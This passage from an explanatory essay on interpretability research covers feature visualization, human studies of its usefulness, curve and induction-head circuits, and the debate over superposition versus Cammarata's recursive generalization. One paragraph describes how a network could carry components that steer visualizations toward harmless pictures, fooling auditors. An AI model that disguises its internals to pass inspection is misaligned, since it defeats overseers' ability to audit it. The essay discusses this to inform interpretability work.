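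This is stronger evidence than the dumbbells, because the researchers saw something inside the network, predicted its effect on behaviour, and confirmed the prediction by altering photographs. However, those photographs came from the same training set as the atlas, so the test doesn't establish how often the patches would work on new ones. Beforehand, the researchers had to choose only two classes to compare. They reported that the atlas revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them", and OpenAI presented the method as a way to help audit networks and find unanticipated problems.

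Still, this was far from a full audit. The researchers did not examine most pairs of the thousand classes, and they acknowledged that many comparisons reveal no such patches. They tested only one model and thought that a different approach would find the patches more systematically. An atlas contains only activations that occurred in the sampled photographs, so it might miss a fault that appears under rare conditions. Averaging can also hide a feature when the grid cells are too large.

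### What people learn from the pictures

The researchers who developed feature visualization were skilled at reading its pictures, and they chose which ones to publish. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether other people could learn anything from the pictures. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

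The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when guided by computed images, so the images were informative. With photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with computed images. People who already knew the technique did no better than those who didn't. Units hand-picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which weakens the suspicion that published images are clear because they were selected.

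One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is a fair answer for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't address the original argument for computing images. If fur and eyes nearly always occur together, a person who wrongly thinks a neuron detects eyes will still pick the right photograph. The test therefore doesn't measure whether people know which of the two is the cause, which matters for foreseeing unusual failures such as the whale with the baseball. The experiment also didn't show anyone both kinds of image at once, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had suggested that the two might work well together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had made a more general defence two years earlier. It checked neurons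 against photographs that activated them to many different degrees and against deliberately varied visualizations, and argued that a detector can be useful to think about even if it sometimes misfires.

InceptionV1 was also a favourable case, because Olah and his collaborators had chosen it for its unusually meaningful-seeming neurons. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine networks. The smallest, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

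None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some of the latest designs were harder. Photographs were more helpful than computed images for every network, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, although that network's computed images were much more helpful than the ordinary version's. Accuracy was about 80% with photographs as the guide, but Zimmermann and colleagues warn that even this figure makes the networks look more interpretable than they are. As in the earlier study, they took the two test photographs from the extremes of a unit's range, and accuracy fell sharply when the photographs produced more similar activations.

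Someone can also design a network so that its feature visualizations mislead. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a demonstration by Robert Geirhos and others that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. The search for a visualization starts from noise and passes through images unlike any photograph. A network could contain extra components that are active only on such images and steer the search to a harmless picture, while the neuron does something else on real photographs. An ordinary classifier has no obvious reason to contain such components, so the danger is small for an engineer debugging her own network. It is larger for an auditor examining a network that someone else built, or one whose training rewarded it for looking good under inspection. The 2018 article warned that training a model on feedback from its own visualizations could lead to "the model fooling us".

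### Newer tests

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task on two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been able only to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other. They could apparently rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the images that did not activate the unit. This advantage differed between networks, so the earlier ranking is unreliable, and the two retested networks change places when each score is measured from its own baseline.

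However, photographs were still more helpful than computed images when people couldn't answer by elimination. Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and they answered correctly 73% of the time with photographs and 64% with computed images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the old task with two others. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph to which a feature responds, and in the other, they described the feature in words. Participants saw a computed image and nine photographs, each with a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how much the computed image helped on its own. It covered six vision transformers, which are image networks with an architecture related to that of language models. The four modern general-purpose models had less interpretable features than an older-style classifier of the same size.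 On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 at locating the classifier's features and 71 at locating those of DINOv2, one of the modern models.

Yet people were most confident when they described DINOv2's features. This is a problem for using visualizations to find errors, because a person who feels sure of a wrong description has no reason to keep checking. The result also casts doubt on experts' impressions of how meaningful a network's neurons are, which made up much of the evidence in the early work.

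Other recent research tries to make checking cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares five methods that explain what a vision neuron responds to. It selects the images shown to human raters more efficiently and combines their answers better, which cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. The study did not test computed images, but at that price researchers could test many more explanations of neurons. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that someone typically still has to inspect computed images by hand to decide whether they are reasonable.

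### What the best image leaves out

A better picture would not solve every problem, because two neurons can have the same best image and behave quite differently. A second neuron with the same weights as the two-pixel neuron, 3 and 4, but a bias of −4 would output ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4). Among images of length 1, both neurons respond most strongly to (0.6, 0.8), so feature visualization would produce the same picture for both. But the first neuron responds to almost anything bright, giving 3 for the image (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 1), while the second gives 0 for both because it responds only to images close to (0.6, 0.8).

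The picture also doesn't show what the network does with the neuron's output. In the invented car detector, fur had a weight of −0.6, so it counted against a car. A visualization of the fur neuron would show fur whether it counted for or against a car. Attribution can estimate which is true for one photograph, but the result may not hold for the next. The bias and the weights on either side of the neuron contain the missing information for every photograph, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them.

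## Circuits and the reading of algorithms from weights

In 2018 Olah began trying to explain neurons using the weights around them, and *Zoom In* made circuits the object of this research. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them.

A feature, in their sense, is a direction in a layer's activations, or in other words a weighted sum of neurons. Often the sum contains only one neuron. Two features in a circuit have a connection only if they are in neighbouring layers. Suppose the list a gives each neuron's share in an earlier feature, the list b does the same for a later feature, and W is the table of weights between the two layers. The strength of the connection is then:

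b · (Wa)

If both features are single neurons, this expression picks out one entry of the table, which in a convolutional network is itself a small grid of weights.

Neurons can be active on the same photographs without forming a circuit. A fur neuron and a snout neuron in the same layer would both respond to most pictures of dogs, but no weight connects them. Their correlation comes from the photographs, and it would weaken on a set of pictures of fur coats. A weight connecting a neuron to one in a later layer stays the same for every image, and researchers can calculate how changing it would affect the later neuron.

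### Three claims and unequal evidence

*Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues modeled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They thought it useful to state strong claims even if one of their own also proved wrong.

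Olah and colleagues based the first claim on thousands of hours spent examining neurons. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from the same year, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The researchers studying the neurons also judged whether they were understood. For the second claim, the team had a handful of circuits worked out in detail. They had expected the weights to be a mess and were surprised to find them so orderly. For universality, they had only seen a few simple features in several networks, and they called this evidence "anecdotal".

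Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some suspected that image networks respond mainly to texture and local patterns, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah's team thought curve detectors were a good test case. Almost everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curves fall in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and their detectors are only a few layers from the pixels.

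### Ten curve detectors

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* examines one of them, neuron 379, in the most detail. Feature visualization always produces curves for these neurons, even when the optimization objective includes a term that rewards variety, which is good evidence that curves cause the response.

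This evidence covers only the neuron's strongest responses, however. To study the rest, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the neuron had been on each. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves, but the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. It seemed to respond weakly or not at all to most of the stimuli that counted as curves.

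The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of its influence on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they visualized which earlier neurons caused the response, many of the images supposedly unrelated to curves seemed to contain faint ones. Their explanation is plausible, but many of those earlier neurons detect lines and curves themselves, so a picture made from them might show curves even if the photograph had none.

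Drawings gave clearer results, with some curves raising the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell while that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

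The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the full circle of orientations, which the researchers explained partly by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found additional detectors in the gaps that nobody had noticed by looking at single neurons. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions.

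*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Its method allows one feature to span several directions, and it finds a single feature that covers every orientation of the curve. On this account, the ten neurons and the sparse autoencoder's features are all parts of one continuous ring. The earlier measurements remain valid, because the neurons still respond to curves. But the first claim in *Zoom In* identifies features with single directions, which may be the wrong unit for the best-studied family of features.

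### From lines to curves

All of these tests compare a neuron's inputs with its output. The weights show how the neuron computes that output. InceptionV1's first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to small edges at a particular angle. The next layers combine these into detectors for rough lines, then for clean lines and small curves, and finally into the curve detectors in mixed3b. At each step, the later neuron has positive weights for earlier neurons that detect lines or curves running along the curve it detects.

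An invented arch detector shows why this works. It covers three positions, left, middle and right, and its inputs are detectors for rising, flat and falling lines. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so those three inputs have a weight of 1. A falling line on the left or a rising line on the right has a weight of −1. All other weights are zero and the bias is −1.5. If each line in the image produces an activation of 1, the results are:

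| Image | Left | Middle | Right | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rising diagonal | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |

A flattened arch might activate the line detectors at the sides only half as much. The sum would be 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, a weak response like neuron 379's response to imperfect curves. The upside-down arch produces the lowest response, as curves facing the wrong way do in the real network.

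The connections span a five-by-five grid of positions. When a small curve detector and a full one have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve across the grid, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. If their orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so a person who understands one of the ten detectors largely understands the rest.

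This reading simplifies the network by setting aside many small weights and ignoring a ReLU. Two steps, with the ReLU between them, separate the layers in this part of InceptionV1, and the published grids show the product of the two sets of weights.

If a description of a circuit's algorithm is right, someone who knows it should be able to write working weights without any training. Olah built such a network with a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared this network's curve detectors with InceptionV1's on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade detectors cope less well than InceptionV1's with changes in colour and texture.

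Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likens this work to that of biologists, who explain a mechanism by taking it apart, finding out what each part does, and sometimes rebuilding it as a model. He regards the rebuilt detectors as a sign that the researchers had divided up this part of the network correctly. A vague or mistaken description would probably not have produced working detectors. Two networks can produce similar outputs in different ways, so similar outputs alone would not prove that InceptionV1 detects curves this way. But the researchers had also found the same pattern in the trained weights, and it is hard to see how both results could come from a misreading.

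### Cars, dogs' heads and the neurons left out

InceptionV1's car detector is a similar case in a later layer, mixed4c. It has positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and its third main input detects car bodies, mostly towards the bottom. Windows or wheels in the wrong place lower the activation. A neuron that responded to car parts in any arrangement would have similar weights at every position.

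*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) questions diagrams like this one. It asks what justifies the choice of a few connections, and how much of the car detector's behaviour would survive if the network had only those. It also points out that explaining cars by wheels and windows leaves open how the previous layer detects wheels and windows. It proposes removing connections automatically and measuring how well the feature's activations are preserved, so that the choice no longer depends on what a researcher finds striking. The criticism is fair for the car circuit as *Zoom In* presents it, but weaker for the curve circuit, which researchers traced back to the pixels and rebuilt.

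Olah and colleagues held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing the weights. InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dogs' heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. Over three layers the two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. If this reading is correct, removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck should mainly harm the recognition of animals that face right. Olah reported that the network misclassified those animals. If recognition of left-facing animals had declined just as much, the proposed circuit would have been wrong.

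Researchers altered the network itself in this experiment, whereas in the test with the whale and the baseball they had altered a photograph. A description of a circuit specifies which parts of the network produce a result and how, so an experiment on those parts can refute it. A feature visualization or a saliency map on its own provides no such prediction to test. But circuit descriptions are narrow in scope, and an accurate description of a dozen neurons reveals little about what the whole model will do. Olah and colleagues hoped that people could eventually break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, but they had not done this for any model.

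*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They seem to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected these neurons, whereas a sceptic could say that curves, cars and dogs are what a person would expect to find. The example shows that researchers can make sense of features they didn't predict, but not how many of the roughly 7,000 neurons that Olah's team had not yet explained could be understood as well.

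The method is also laborious. The team planned to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months, and *Curve Detectors* concludes that a complete investigation of the ten neurons "would take a book". Even at one month for every ten neurons, InceptionV1 would take more than eighty years, and it is tiny by the standards of language models. *Curve Detectors* replies that the detailed study was optional, because a visualization and a few photographs usually reveal a family's main function at a glance, and the researchers had understood the basics of the curve family that way. But that understanding was only an impression until the months of work produced strong evidence for it.

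Rabiza discusses a related doubt from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued that a map of parts is not much use when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza answers that researchers can use larger units, such as circuits, and accept that some detail stays hidden. In his talk, Olah suggested that researchers working on very large models could group circuits into a hierarchy or study only the differences between a new network and one they already understand. He admitted that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

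### Whether the same circuits recur

The value of this work depends a good deal on universality. If the same circuits form across models, researchers can describe each circuit once and build what Olah and colleagues imagined as a "periodic table of visual features". If not, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these don't change every year. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could continue in the second case, but it would be a different and less rewarding science.

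Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Some of these features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Other researchers had already reported that neurons in separately trained networks are often highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. A detector for fur texture in one network would also be highly correlated with a detector for dogs' bodies in another. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of several models and check that the same pattern of weights connects them.

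All four networks were convolutional, so their similarity might come from their design. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for curve detectors in a vision transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolution. It used features from sparse autoencoders, because single neurons in these networks are hard to interpret. In the second layer, it found features that each responded to curves at a particular angle and together covered all angles. Tracing one detector backwards showed that colour contrasts combine into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and simple curves into a more complex curve. This is much the same sequence as in InceptionV1.

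It is the best evidence so far that a visual circuit can recur in a very different architecture, but the researchers traced only one curve circuit. They also estimated the connections from gradients, which leave out the details of attention, instead of comparing the weights themselves. Curves are an easy case for universality because they are useful to any network trained on photographs, and animals' visual systems seem to contain curve detectors as well. As evidence against universality, Olah mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Universality is therefore well supported for simple visual features but still mostly a guess for complex ones.

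### What an attention head reads and writes

None of these methods applied directly to the attention heads of language models. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out how to read a head's weights. They began with transformers with only one or two attention layers and no MLP layers.

An attention head does two things. It determines how much to draw on each earlier token, and it copies something from those tokens into the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that a separate table of weights governs each of these. If hᵢ is the residual stream at the current token and hⱼ is the stream at an earlier one, the first table, W_QK, gives the pair a score:

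score(i, j) = hᵢ · (W_QK hⱼ)

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the highest scores. The second table, W_OV, determines what the head copies:

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_OV hⱼ)

The letters stand for query and key in the first table and for output and value in the second. In a model with a single attention layer, each hⱼ depends only on the token at position j and on the position itself. Researchers can therefore convert the first table into a list of which words attend to which, and the second into a list of which next words become more likely when the head attends to a given word.

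These lists predict particular mistakes. Suppose a head has learned "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", where the dots stand for other words. At both "in" and "at", the head attends back to "keep". What it copies depends only on "keep", so it must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in each case. The head therefore also makes "keep ... in bay" more likely, an error that Elhage and colleagues could derive from the weights.

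The models in this study were far simpler than useful ones. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters in a typical language model, because they could not yet explain those layers in the same way.

### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used this to continue repeated text. If a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. They called the second-layer heads responsible "induction heads".

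Suppose A is "Marta" and B is "Okafor", each a single token, and a story that has mentioned Marta Okafor once has just reached "Marta" again. In the first layer, a head that attends to the previous token has already copied "Marta" into the stream at "Okafor", so that stream now includes the information that the preceding token was "Marta". In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Marta" gives high scores to positions whose previous token was "Marta", so it attends to "Okafor". Its W_OV table then copies "Okafor" into the current stream, which makes "Okafor" score higher as the next token.

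Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head can attend to fifty positions, and that the matching position scores 5 and the others score 0. Softmax then gives the match e⁵ / (e⁵ + 49) of the attention, or about 0.75. If full attention to "Okafor" would raise its score by 8, a 0.75 share raises it by about 6.

A model with one ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because the stream at "Okafor" does not yet contain information about which word came before it. The mechanism also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still attended to the right places, which memorised phrases could not explain.

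Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed a much larger role for these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), suggesting that they might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. By in-context learning, the researchers meant that language models predict later words in a text better than early ones because they can use the preceding text. They measured it by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th.

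"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models showed neither change. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each token's key could include information from the previous token, which makes induction heads possible in a single layer, and one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement. In small attention-only models, the researchers switched off individual heads after training, and in-context learning fell sharply when those were induction heads.

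These results are also some evidence for universality, since the same two-step circuit formed in many separately trained models. But those models had closely related designs, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of network than the curve detectors in a vision transformer are.

For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Induction heads appeared at the same time as the improvement, but other parts of the model may have changed during that period and caused it. Some heads in larger models passed the test for induction heads but did more than copy, such as attending to the matching word in a translation of the same sentence. It may be that the simple mechanism develops into a more abstract one, or that a test based on repeated random tokens picks out heads whose most important work is something else. Nobody had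 read the weights of those heads closely enough to tell. The measure of in-context learning is also narrow. A lower error at the 500th token may come largely from repeated names and phrases, while many people use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a new task from a few examples.

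## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers could read the curve and car circuits because each neuron in them had a function that a person could name. Many neurons have no such obvious function. The best-known is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (usually written 4e:55). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description of it as a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Neurons like this make circuits hard to read. A strong positive weight from 4e:55 to a neuron in the next layer might help the later neuron detect cats or cars, and a researcher can't tell which from the weight alone.

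Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things with no obvious connection. This observation depends partly on the observer, since one person may see a connection that another misses. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. People often confuse the observation with the explanation. *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, for instance, describes polysemantic neurons as combining features "under superposition", as though the cause were settled. Since October 2026, researchers have been arguing about whether superposition is the right explanation even for neuron 4e:55.

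### More features than neurons

A network combines unrelated concepts in one neuron because it has too few neurons to give each concept its own. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Far fewer of these would be familiar concepts like "dog", because recognising dogs well also requires narrower concepts, such as a dog's face.

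Elhage and a larger group of co-authors studied a way round this limit in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network receives a list x of feature values, each between 0 and 1, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it measures how far h points along each of those directions. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, penalizing errors more heavily on features that the researchers marked as important.

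The researchers varied how often each feature was zero, which they called its sparsity. The network had five features to store, but h had room for only two numbers. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions of the network also produced triangles and tetrahedra.

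The pentagon is simple enough to check by hand. Five features, A to E, have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in order around a circle. A feature's reading is the sum of the cosines of the angles between its direction and each active feature's direction, plus a bias of −0.31, with negative results set to zero. The cosine is 1 for a feature and itself, about 0.31 for neighbours and about −0.81 for features two places apart.

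| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the bias is just large enough to cancel its overlap with B and E. The network outputs 0.69 for A, which is too low, but it identifies the right feature. It also handles neighbouring features well when both are active. A and C, however, nearly cancel each other. Each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero, so the network misses both. B, which is absent, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the network wrongly represents it as present.

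How well this scheme works depends on how often such pairs occur. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. There are five ways to have one active feature and five ways to have exactly two that are not neighbours, so these bad pairs are p/(1 − p) times as common as single active features. If p is one half, the two are equally common and the scheme fails. If p is 0.01, there are 99 inputs with one active feature for every input with a bad pair. The scheme therefore relies on sparsity, and most things a network could represent, such as a bullet train or a particular Roman emperor, are absent from nearly every input.

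If the two numbers in h are neurons and A's direction lies along the first, that neuron has an activation of 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Somebody who examined only that neuron would see it respond to a mix of unrelated features. The original features are still represented as directions across both neurons, and researchers who believed that real networks work this way trained sparse autoencoders to recover those directions.

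The toy model shows that training can produce such an arrangement on its own when features are sparse enough. But the researchers chose the features themselves and, in the basic version, made them occur independently. In a real network, nobody has a list of the features, so it is much harder to tell whether a neuron's several meanings are separate features that share it.

*Zoom In* had offered the example of a car detector in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread its output over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, as if the network were using spare capacity to represent cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* added evidence from language models, examining more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It found that early layers represent many features in superposition, each through a combination of a few neurons. In middle layers, some features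 that depend on the wider context seemed to have their own neurons. This suggested that the mixing was worse in some parts of a network than in others.

### The V in a cat's face

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects the standard explanation of 4e:55, although he co-wrote *Zoom In* and says the evidence for superposition had convinced him too. He published the essay on 15 October 2026 at Goodfire, an AI startup, and calls it a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his account of reopening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times. After a few seconds of asking what one thing they might all show, he concluded that 4e:55 detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows to the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

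The neuron responds to other pointed things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions pool tables and reports that a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and says rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

The flames and the pool tables are the best evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes, because "V shape" predicts them and "cats and cars" does not. The Dobermann and the snail are less useful, because they are neither cats nor cars, so the old description also predicts no response to them. Better tests would be a round-faced cat, a car photographed squarely from the side, and a plain drawing of a V, like the drawings that confirmed the curve detectors. The cat legs in the original description also need explaining. Two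 legs can form a V, but someone already looking for V shapes can find one in almost any picture.

Cammarata has since qualified the claim. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. This is weaker than the claim that the neuron is simply a V detector, and probably more accurate, since a neuron so late in the network can draw on plenty of earlier detectors for fur and headlights.

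Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which makes this reading of 4e:55 look less like a lucky guess. He says that, to his knowledge, nobody had noticed these neurons. People tend to describe pictures with nouns, so he suggests asking how one would describe a neuron if groups of nouns were not allowed.

Cammarata also rejects the idea that the circuit with the car and the dogs spreads a car feature across dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron would have to respond to that particular combination and recover the car, as Wᵀ does in the toy model, and he found none that does. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published example. One example is not much support for a hypothesis that shaped several years of research, though the evidence from language models doesn't depend on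 it.

### Growing by branches

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, which holds that a neuron's several meanings develop as related branches of one concept. In his example, a language model's neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a sensible extension of the one before. He traces the idea to a neglected subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a paper he co-wrote in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

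On both accounts, neurons have several meanings, but for opposite reasons. Under superposition, two things can share a neuron because they are unrelated and so seldom occur together, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network has found a similarity between them. If the sharing is arbitrary, knowing one of a neuron's meanings doesn't help researchers work out the others, and they have to separate the meanings throughout the network before they can study it. If the meanings are related, researchers can study the neurons as they are.

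However, someone who sees only the finished neuron may be unable to tell the two apart. The letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" have no obvious connection, so a researcher who had never seen "diy" would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. Because a long enough chain of small, sensible steps can connect almost any two things, the hypothesis could be made to fit any observation unless someone can show the steps.

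Cammarata has sometimes been able to show how a neuron's seemingly unrelated inputs are connected. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but decoding the strings and translating the Bengali both turned up "pr" words. He says the possible reasons a neuron might look polysemantic include recursive generalization, superposition, poor tools, wrong explanations built on those tools, and a network that learned badly.

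### InceptionV1 trained again

Cammarata uses that last possibility to explain why he and his colleagues had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1. He blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He trained the network again with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

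If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, a network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, should have been just as messy. The result is therefore strong evidence against superposition, at least in this layer. It shows that an interpretable network of this size is possible, but not what went wrong in the original. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the old architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He describes them as spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

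He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones have a single neuron that covers many kinds of car, where the larger ones have several neurons for particular kinds. Superposition instead predicts that as neurons become scarcer, more of them will respond to both cars and unrelated things such as dogs or lettering.

The weak point of the new work is its method of judging interpretability. Cammarata labelled images for the curve detectors without seeing the activations, and Borowski and colleagues had strangers predict how neurons would respond. In the new work, a very experienced reader who already had a theory about what he would find judged what was "easily interpretable". Colin and colleagues found that people can be most confident about the features they locate least well. Anyone can browse the retrained network, so other researchers can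 repeat the judgement under stricter conditions.

### Counting neurons with one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of what he calls "neuron poles" do a single main job, though many also do a few minor, related ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the last 2–4%.

Counting poles makes sense because neurons in many newer language models differ from the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each has two lists of input weights, called the gate (g) and the up weights (u), which it applies to the residual stream h:

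activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero. Suppose the gate term is 3, which SiLU turns into 2.86. If the up term is 2, the activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If the up term is −2, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector w by the activation and adds the result to the stream, so it adds 5.7w in the first case and subtracts 5.7w in the second. Both can strongly affect later layers. The strongly positive and strongly negative ends of the activation's range are the neuron's poles.

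A neuron that responds to legal contracts with positive activations and to birdsong with negative ones would count as two poles, each responding to one thing. This is fair, because later layers can use the sign to distinguish the two. But a result that holds for 90% of poles doesn't necessarily hold for 90% of neurons.

Earlier studies had produced far lower numbers. Cammarata cites *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a study of GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 text passages marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the activations on other passages from the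 explanation alone, and the score measured how well its predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure.

The figures of 1.7% and 90% measure different things, and thezvi, who admires the work, says plainly that the share of understandable neurons has not risen from one to the other. The 2023 study tested whether a neuron's activations could be predicted from GPT-4's explanation of it. A neuron could fail because it responded to a jumble of things, because GPT-4 explained it poorly, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a good explanation. The new audit checks whether a neuron has one main job, but such a neuron's weaker activations can still be hard to predict. The two studies also examined different models.

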